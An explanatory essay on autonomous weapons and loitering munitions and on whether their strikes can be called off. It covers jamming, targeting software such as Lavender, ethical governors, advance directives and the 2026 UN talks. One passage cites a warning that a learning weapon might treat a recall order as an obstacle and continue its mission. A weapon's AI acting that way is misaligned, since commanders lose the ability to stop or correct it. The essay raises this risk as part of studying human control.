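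Jamming the control link usually defeats an attack by a small drone that a pilot steers by video. The obvious remedy is to let the drone finish the attack by itself. The pilot picks a target on the screen, the software locks on to its image, and the drone steers itself through the stretch where the jamming is worst.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of Ukrainian drone attacks from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. These are wartime estimates without a controlled comparison, but even if they are only partly right, armies have a clear motive to adopt the technology. Raising the success rate from 15 to 75 per cent cuts the number of drones needed for each hit from six or seven to one or two.

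Jamming a drone's link also blocks any order to cancel the strike. Suppose a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour locks on to a truck a kilometre away and then loses contact. It flies for another 36 seconds, and the pilot cannot stop it. With a working link and the 17-second stopping time, she could have cancelled in response to anything that happened in the first 19 seconds. Jammers tend to be near whatever they protect, so the link often fails just when the drone's camera would have given the pilot the clearest view.

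A person chose the truck, so this can happen even with a drone that is not an autonomous weapon. Much of the loss of control in Ukraine may therefore come from delegating the last stretch of flight, while people still choose most targets.

Armies can also counter jamming without making drones autonomous. Both armies in Ukraine fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which carries the picture and the commands without any radio signal to jam. The pilot can still turn the drone away until the steering cut-off, although the fibre can snag or break and its length limits the range.

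Makers claim more than combat evidence has confirmed. AeroVironment's software for the new Switchblades can detect, classify and track people, vehicles and ships even when communications are poor, according to Seapower's *AV Unveils Next Generation of Switchblade Loitering Munitions*, which relays the company's announcement. The announcement also lists the wave-off function. These features may both work as claimed, but a munition that has lost its link cannot receive a wave-off, even if it can still recognise a truck. The company mentions hundreds of combat engagements over 13 years but gives no results for this software under jamming, in Ukraine or elsewhere.

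It is harder to establish whether drones there choose their own targets. Bode and Watts reviewed 24 loitering munitions in 2023 and found references to artificial intelligence for only two, Russia's Lancet-3 and Turkey's Kargu-2. In March 2026, in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz described a loitering munition that flies to an area, compares what it detects with a trained model of Russian tanks, and destroys the first one it finds. He notes that nobody could recall the weapon after launch. He considers it feasible now but does not report that any army has used it.

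Colijn and Podar (2025) warn in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* that a weapon that learns might receive a recall order and carry on because it treats the order as an obstacle to its mission. CEPA knows of no evidence that anyone has used a self-learning autonomous weapon on the battlefield. At present, a recall order is much more likely to fail because of a jammed radio.

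A drone can be set to either abandon or continue its attack when its link fails. If it abandons the attack, silence counts as a no, as it did for Ivry's pilots, but a cheap jammer can then protect any target. An army whose drones face jamming every day therefore has an obvious reason to prefer that they continue, which makes silence count as permission.

### Software that proposes targets

Some software searches intelligence data for likely targets but does not control weapons. It passes the targets to people, who decide whether to attack. An ordinary aircraft may then carry out the strike, which can be stopped in all the ways an ordinary strike can.

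The value of that consent depends partly on what the software shows. Saxon reproduces a scale of automation by the engineer T. B. Sheridan, which distinguishes between a computer that offers a complete set of options, one that narrows them to a few, and one that suggests a single option. A person still decides in each case, but an officer who sees only one name cannot tell which others the computer rejected, or how narrowly, and has to look for reasons to refuse the one she sees.

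In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call reported, from interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that the army had used a program called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants. It said that its systems were tools for analysts and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

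The two accounts are partly compatible, because the military was describing what its directives require and the officer was describing what he did. An army can require an independent check and still have officers who skip it when the list is long. But one anonymous officer's habit does not show what was typical across the army, and he may have been describing the busiest weeks of the war.

If reviews often took only 20 seconds, they could not have caught the errors that mattered. An officer might notice in that time that a name is a woman's, but not consider whether the reasons for targeting the person make sense. Suppose a program marks 50 men and wrongly includes five who have never fought. An officer who checks only whether each target is a man will approve all 50 in about 17 minutes, whereas Ivry had 53 minutes for one plane.

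Targeting software could also make decisions slower and better informed. If a program finds in a minute what used to take analysts a day, commanders could spend the rest of the day checking the result. They could instead use that time to approve more targets, and a commander under pressure to produce targets probably will.

Hours may pass between a strike's approval and the aircraft's takeoff, and the army can cancel at any time in between. But the people who take over the strike may know very little about why it was approved. In many modern missions, as Saxon describes them, pilots check that their bombs carry the right coordinates and seem to be working, and then drop them. Their chain of command is responsible for making sure that the target is the right one.

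Software can also remove reasons for doubt in the cockpit. An F-16 pilot has to compare readings from several sensors to judge whether an approaching aircraft is hostile. The F-35's designers meant its computers to combine the readings and present the best answer. Colonel Denny Traas of the Dutch defence staff welcomed this when Saxon interviewed him in 2015. "Whether it's correct or not, I don't know," he said, but at least he would not have to spend time assessing the sources. A pilot with that display can still hold fire, but she no longer sees the disagreement between sensors that might have made her doubt the aircraft was hostile.

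## Designs and rules meant to keep delegated strikes cancellable

The abort functions on weapons in service work only if a person notices a reason to stop in time and can still send the weapon a command. Engineers, philosophers and diplomats have proposed measures for cases where the supervisor is too slow or the communications link fails. The table shows which strikes each measure could stop if it worked as intended.

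| Measure | New facts | Target no longer lawful | Commander relents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Live supervision with override | If the supervisor notices them | If she recognises the change | Yes |
| Limits on area, duration and number of strikes | Between missions | Between missions | Between missions |
| Warning to people at the target | Civilians can leave | Soldiers can surrender | Only by adding time |
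| Shutdown when the link fails | Stops every strike | Stops every strike | Stops every strike |
| Cancellation by the weapon itself | If its sensors detect them | If its software recognises the change | No |

### Supervision and limits

A supervisor with an override can act on any reason, including one she can't explain, as long as she is paying attention. In *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt describes two ways of losing that attention. People stop concentrating when they watch a slow machine do almost nothing for hours. If the machine acts faster than they can follow, they feel powerless and may not step in even when things are going badly, for fear of being blamed.

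Devitt suggests that slow machines report to their supervisors only when something changes. The Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance boat, already crosses the ocean by itself and switches to remote operation when it needs human oversight, for instance to avoid a collision. A munition on a nine-hour search could likewise contact its supervisor only when needed, so the supervisor would be less tired when it did. But if refugees were driving vehicles that matched the target profile, the munition would report only that it had found targets.

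Limits end a weapon's permission to attack without anyone having to notice a problem. Government experts negotiating at the United Nations in Geneva considered several. Their draft of December 2025, CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), would have had states restrict the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon carries out autonomously. (The initials stand for the convention under which the experts meet, their group, and lethal autonomous weapons systems.)

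A short time limit reduces how long a weapon keeps acting on old information. Suppose refugees turn onto a road at a random time between 10:00 and noon and stay there. A drone with permission to search for targets for the full two hours would keep searching for an average of one hour after they arrived. If the army gave permission for only 15 minutes at a time and checked the road before each renewal, the average would fall to seven and a half minutes. To renew permission, the army would need extra flights home or a communications link to the drone.

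A cap on strikes limits how often a weapon can repeat a mistake. If a drone with four missiles mistook refugees' vehicles for troop carriers but needed new permission after each strike, it could hit only one vehicle without further approval. The cap would also give the commander a chance to call off the remaining strikes, but it would not prevent the first.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also proposes restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank is far less likely than a bus borrowed by the military to be a civilian object by the time the weapon finds it, so the rule avoids many changes of legal status without anyone having to detect them. It does not protect a tank crew who want to surrender, or a child who walks up to the tank.

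### Warnings and lost links

The law of war already requires attackers to give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. An army that sends a weapon to search a road cannot telephone the people at risk, as it could before bombing a particular house, because it does not know who they will be. It has to warn everyone in the area or have the weapon give a warning when it finds a target.

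If a munition sounds a siren 30 seconds before it hits a truck, the driver can run. A supervisor watching the video might also see two children climb out of the back, whom the target profile didn't account for. In the earlier example, she needed 17 seconds to notice, decide and turn the munition away, so here she can respond to anything that happens in the first 13 seconds. She also has those 13 seconds to relent. But a badly wounded soldier can't run from the munition, and a siren gives a driver time to hide the truck under a bridge, so armies will seldom want to use one against vehicles.

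Automatic shutdown is meant for when no order can reach the weapon. For example, a control station could transmit a signal every two seconds, and the weapon could break off after missing three in a row. Jamming would then take six seconds to trigger the shutdown. If the weapon cannot turn away in its last five seconds, jamming must begin at least 11 seconds before impact to stop the attack. Jamming that begins during a ten-second dive would be too late. Engineers could shorten the six-second wait, but brief interruptions would then abort more attacks that should have continued.

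A commander who relents after losing contact gets what she wants from this design, though so does an enemy with a cheap jammer.

Losing its communications link can also leave a weapon with less evidence about its target. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describes a drone that normally identifies targets using its own camera, a human operator and outside intelligence. If an enemy cuts its communications, the drone has only its camera and its own software. These may not provide enough evidence to justify an attack, so the drone may have to withdraw.

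In the 2012 edition of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon adopted a compromise for uncrewed aircraft and vehicles whose weapons attack only targets that a person has selected. If they lose communications, they must not select new targets themselves, but the rule does not prohibit them from finishing an attack on a target that an operator has already chosen. The drone in the earlier example, which lost contact a kilometre from a truck, could still fly its last 36 seconds with nobody able to stop it.

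### Weapons that cancel their own attacks

Devitt imagines a projectile on its way to a building when a child walks in. For most of the history of long-range weapons, the projectile would still have hit, and people would have called the death terrible but not immoral. A projectile that detected the child could abort, change course or adjust its payload. It might also compare the harm from hitting different corners of the building, faster than a person could.

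One argument that machines could cancel strikes better than people is that they can respond later. The hypothetical 25-second missile could respond to a child for about 12 seconds longer than its operator could. A machine also has no life to protect, so an army can let it wait, and accept its loss, where a soldier might shoot out of fear.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long made this case, and he proposed a design called the "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. This program sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon. It checks each proposal against prohibitions drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement, estimates the harm to civilians, and blocks any attack that fails these checks.

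Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott propose a minimal design that would only block attacks on protected targets, such as hospitals, vehicles marked with a red cross and people surrendering. Humans would still decide what to attack.

The minimal version would have prevented the strike on the hospital in Kunduz if the hospital's location had reached the aircraft. It might not protect a child beside a military truck, because the truck is a lawful target. Arkin's governor would weigh the risk to the child against the military advantage, but it would need an up-to-date figure for that advantage. The minimal version is easier to build because it doesn't have to weigh the two.

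Neither design would necessarily spare someone whom soldiers may legally kill. In Afghanistan, a little girl herding goats circled former Pentagon official Paul Scharre's sniper team and radioed its position to the Taliban. The team did not target her. Devitt retells the story and notes that an autonomous weapon programmed to kill might legally have targeted her. Someone could add a rule against shooting children, but they would know to add it only because Scharre has told the story.

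An enemy can also use false data to get a strike cancelled. In another of Devitt's examples, a tank crew is aiming at a lawful target when an enemy tampers with its data feed to show civilians in front of the target. Civilians really are walking past, so the crew is right to hold fire, but only by luck. If the enemy had instead shown an empty street, the crew might have killed the civilians.

Devitt draws here on the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it if it were false. The tank crew fails this test because it would have believed civilians were present even if the street had been empty. Engineers could apply the same idea to a weapon that cancels its own attacks by running an attack twice, once with a child-sized figure at the door and once without, keeping everything else the same. If the weapon breaks off both times,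 it is responding to something other than the figure.

Software that can only block strikes people have already decided on can still lead to more unlawful strikes if it makes those people less careful. Suppose ten proposed strikes are unlawful and the officers reviewing them catch four, so six go ahead. The army then adds software that blocks one in five of the unlawful strikes the officers miss. About five go ahead if the officers still catch four (6 × 0.8 = 4.8), but about seven do if they rely on the software and catch only one themselves (9 × 0.8 = 7.2).

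### What testing could show

Arkin and his colleagues tested the ethical governor in computer simulations. In one, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because its rules put cemeteries off limits. The simulation showed that the program could apply a rule to information it already had, but not that a camera could recognise a cemetery from the air, let alone a surrender.

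A weapon's confidence score for a target is a poor substitute for testing. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that reports 95 per cent confidence that the object ahead is an enemy truck. The figure measures how well the object fits what the software learned from its training data. In fog, the software might classify every vehicle as a truck, and an enemy could fool it with cardboard wheels.

To show at the usual 95 per cent confidence that a weapon misses fewer than one surrender in 100, an army would need about 300 staged surrenders without a miss. A weapon that missed one in 100 would have only about a 5 per cent chance of getting through that many, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trials without a miss. The trials would also have to resemble wartime conditions, including the weather, uniforms and frightened people, and an army might have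 to repeat some of them after a software update.

Cummings, who studied how many drones one person can control, doubts people's ability to supervise weapons. She argues for relying less on a person to watch each attack and more on people to certify the weapon beforehand through rigorous testing. Her proposal suits failures like the shooting down of the British Tornado, where a test with descending friendly aircraft might have exposed the flaw in the computer's criteria.

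Certification covers a type of weapon, whereas the decision to cancel concerns a particular strike. Even if a certified weapon makes only one mistake in a thousand attacks, a supervisor who sees that mistake happening still needs an override. Certification helps even less when a commander decides to spare the target, because the weapon she wants to stop is working correctly.

Armies could also certify that the override works. They might require, for example, that an abort order reach the weapon within two seconds in 99 of 100 attempts under jamming, and that the manufacturer state how close the weapon can get to its target and still turn away. Brochures for weapons in service rarely include such figures.

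### Orders written in advance

Devitt proposes an "advance control directive" for weapons that operate where a commander can't reach them, act too fast for a commander to follow, or are too numerous to watch. The idea comes from medicine, where patients can refuse treatments such as tube feeding or resuscitation in advance, in case they become unable to decide.

The commander would prepare the directive before deployment with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. They would run the weapon through many invented situations, slowing down a fast weapon and speeding up a slow one so that people could consider each choice at their own pace. The directive would set out the weapon's permitted missions, suitable terrain and weather, the legal limits, the risks the commander accepts and who is responsible for each function. Once out of contact, the weapon would compare its sensor readings with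 the situations in the directive, act as the directive prescribes and keep a record for the commander to review.

Devitt argues that if an army is justified in using an autonomous weapon, it should have a directive that sets out the justification. She does not claim that a directive makes any particular weapon acceptable. Her less controversial examples include robots that search for trapped miners and torpedoes sent to disable a ship.

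Writing a directive for an autonomous weapon could expose bad assumptions. For a strike like the one on Salah Shehadeh, the drafter would have to specify how the weapon should treat a hut when nobody knows who is inside. A lawyer might object to a written instruction to treat it as empty.

Devitt reports the main evidence against her own proposal. Studies have often found that advance care directives fail to produce the outcomes that matter to patients. A dying patient's condition changes quickly, and discussing every combination of illness, treatment and prognosis beforehand is very hard. She replies that people can restrict a machine to a few functions they can plan for. That is plausible for a torpedo hunting one ship in open water, but much less so for a drone over a road where refugees may appear.

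The comparison with medicine has another weakness. A patient's directive normally takes effect once she can no longer decide. Until then she can revoke it, and doctors who kept following it while she objected would wrong her. A commander who has lost contact with a weapon can still decide. She may have the report about the refugees at headquarters but no way to send her decision to the weapon.

One test of whether a directive preserves reversibility is whether the strike would stop for a reason that nobody wrote down. Suppose a directive requires the weapon to break off if a vehicle marked with a red cross comes within 200 metres. If a marked ambulance drives up, the weapon turns away, but nobody has reversed a decision, because the commander ordered the strike on condition that no such vehicle was near. If the vehicle is an unmarked minibus full of wounded people, the weapon attacks. The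 directive has replaced a later decision with an earlier one, which may sometimes be better. Devitt accepts that the machine will be unable to revise a decision or depart from the authorised actions.

She also holds that a commander who signs based on partial or misleading information has not decided freely enough to be morally responsible. This principle would help investigators after a strike, but it would not stop a weapon from following a directive that new facts had made outdated.

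A directive could expire unless the commander renewed it, which would keep the decision partly open. For example, an uncrewed submarine might have to surface every six hours and wait for new permission. The commander could then cancel for any reason, including pity, but her decision might take up to six hours to take effect.

### Control that varies by weapon and use

The lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini think the level of human control should vary by weapon. They want strict control by default, with people choosing the targets, and would allow looser control in agreed cases, such as defence against incoming missiles. A munition over a town might then need consent for each strike, while a ship's gun could fire unless its crew vetoed it.

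This approach accounts for how much time people have to decide. Requiring human consent before a strike does little harm when a munition can circle for another minute, but it could lead to the loss of a ship that has only ten seconds to respond. However, the same weapon can move from one kind of use to another, as the Patriot did in 2003. Somebody would have to notice the change, and commanders would then have to tighten control.

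Directive 3000.09 covers many kinds of weapons but does not prescribe the same controls for all of them. Its 2012 provision on ending engagements can be met either by breaking off the engagement or by asking the operator for more input. The 2023 definition of autonomous weapons includes systems with or without an override, so it does not by itself require designers to include one.

### The text that UN experts adopted in September 2026

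States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The 1980 treaty has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). From 2024 to 2026, its expert group worked on a list of possible elements for a future agreement.

The December 2025 draft came close to requiring that people be able to cancel a strike. States would have had to ensure that someone could deactivate an autonomous weapon in time "and/or" that the weapon could destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "or", a mine that switched itself off after 30 days would have met the requirement even if nobody could stop it from attacking a ship before then.

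On 4 September 2026, the last day of the talks, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the experts to retain the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon, and a measure allowing only a human to change its targets and mission parameters. That night the convention's 128 parties reached consensus, according to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026).

Delegates had to cut the text to get the report adopted. The day before, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had deleted one paragraph. He explained in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some delegations rejected the word "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened existing obligations. The adopted report says that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, according to Human Rights Watch's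 *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). But it drops references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, changes that Human Rights Watch blames on Russia, the United States and others. Dropping the reference to reliability is serious for weapons that cancel their own attacks, because people depend on them to recognise the reason to stop.

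Governments assessed the remaining practical measures differently. At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Italy welcomed measures that put human judgement and control into practice, while Panama regretted the lack of practical guidance on applying them. France listed several missing subjects, including the technical details of testing and limits on a system's ability to modify its own mission parameters. Human Rights Watch did not mention the ability to deactivate a weapon in its account of the cuts, which is weak evidence that this measure survived.

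The experts did agree on a description of the weapons. Before the adoption, in den Bosch recorded that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. He also distinguished between a category of targets that the weapon chooses from and a specific group that personnel have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. A weapon that searches for any military truck fits the description, while one sent against a column that the staff has already found seems to fall outside it. This fits the moral argument that people should have considered the targets themselves.

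The adopted text is not binding. According to a United Nations transcript of the last day, Türkiye said that the references to control and human judgement, in its view, set no standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. A state that shares this view could accept the whole report and keep building weapons that nobody can call back.

### Two more years of talks

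Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. It called human control important for compliance with the law of war but wanted each state to decide how to exercise that control. Under that approach, a state could count programming a weapon before launch as control.

The United States praised the description of the weapons and the passages on control and human judgement. It asked for more time to work out how existing law applies and when states should review modified weapons. It also proposed that states voluntarily exchange information about their practice.

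Austria had already objected to this kind of proposal, saying another mandate for deliberation would not settle the outstanding issues. It called for negotiations on a protocol and complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes to the text at the last minute. Switzerland also wanted a legally binding instrument, though it would accept one that combined binding and political commitments.

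By September, 76 states supported negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, which is a majority of the parties, but the parties decide by consensus. Before the Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, campaigners asked in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026).

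The conference ended early on 21 November with a weaker result. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing Swiss public radio and television, reports that the parties settled on the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate". It also says that the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement.

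The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and again asked states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. It noted that the month before, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control.

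With a ban on targeting people, soldiers on foot would not have to depend on a machine to recognise their surrender, but the ban would not by itself give anyone a way to cancel a strike on a truck or a radar. If the experts take up the December draft again, changing its "and/or" to "and" would require both a way for people to deactivate the weapon in time and a mechanism in the weapon that shuts it down.
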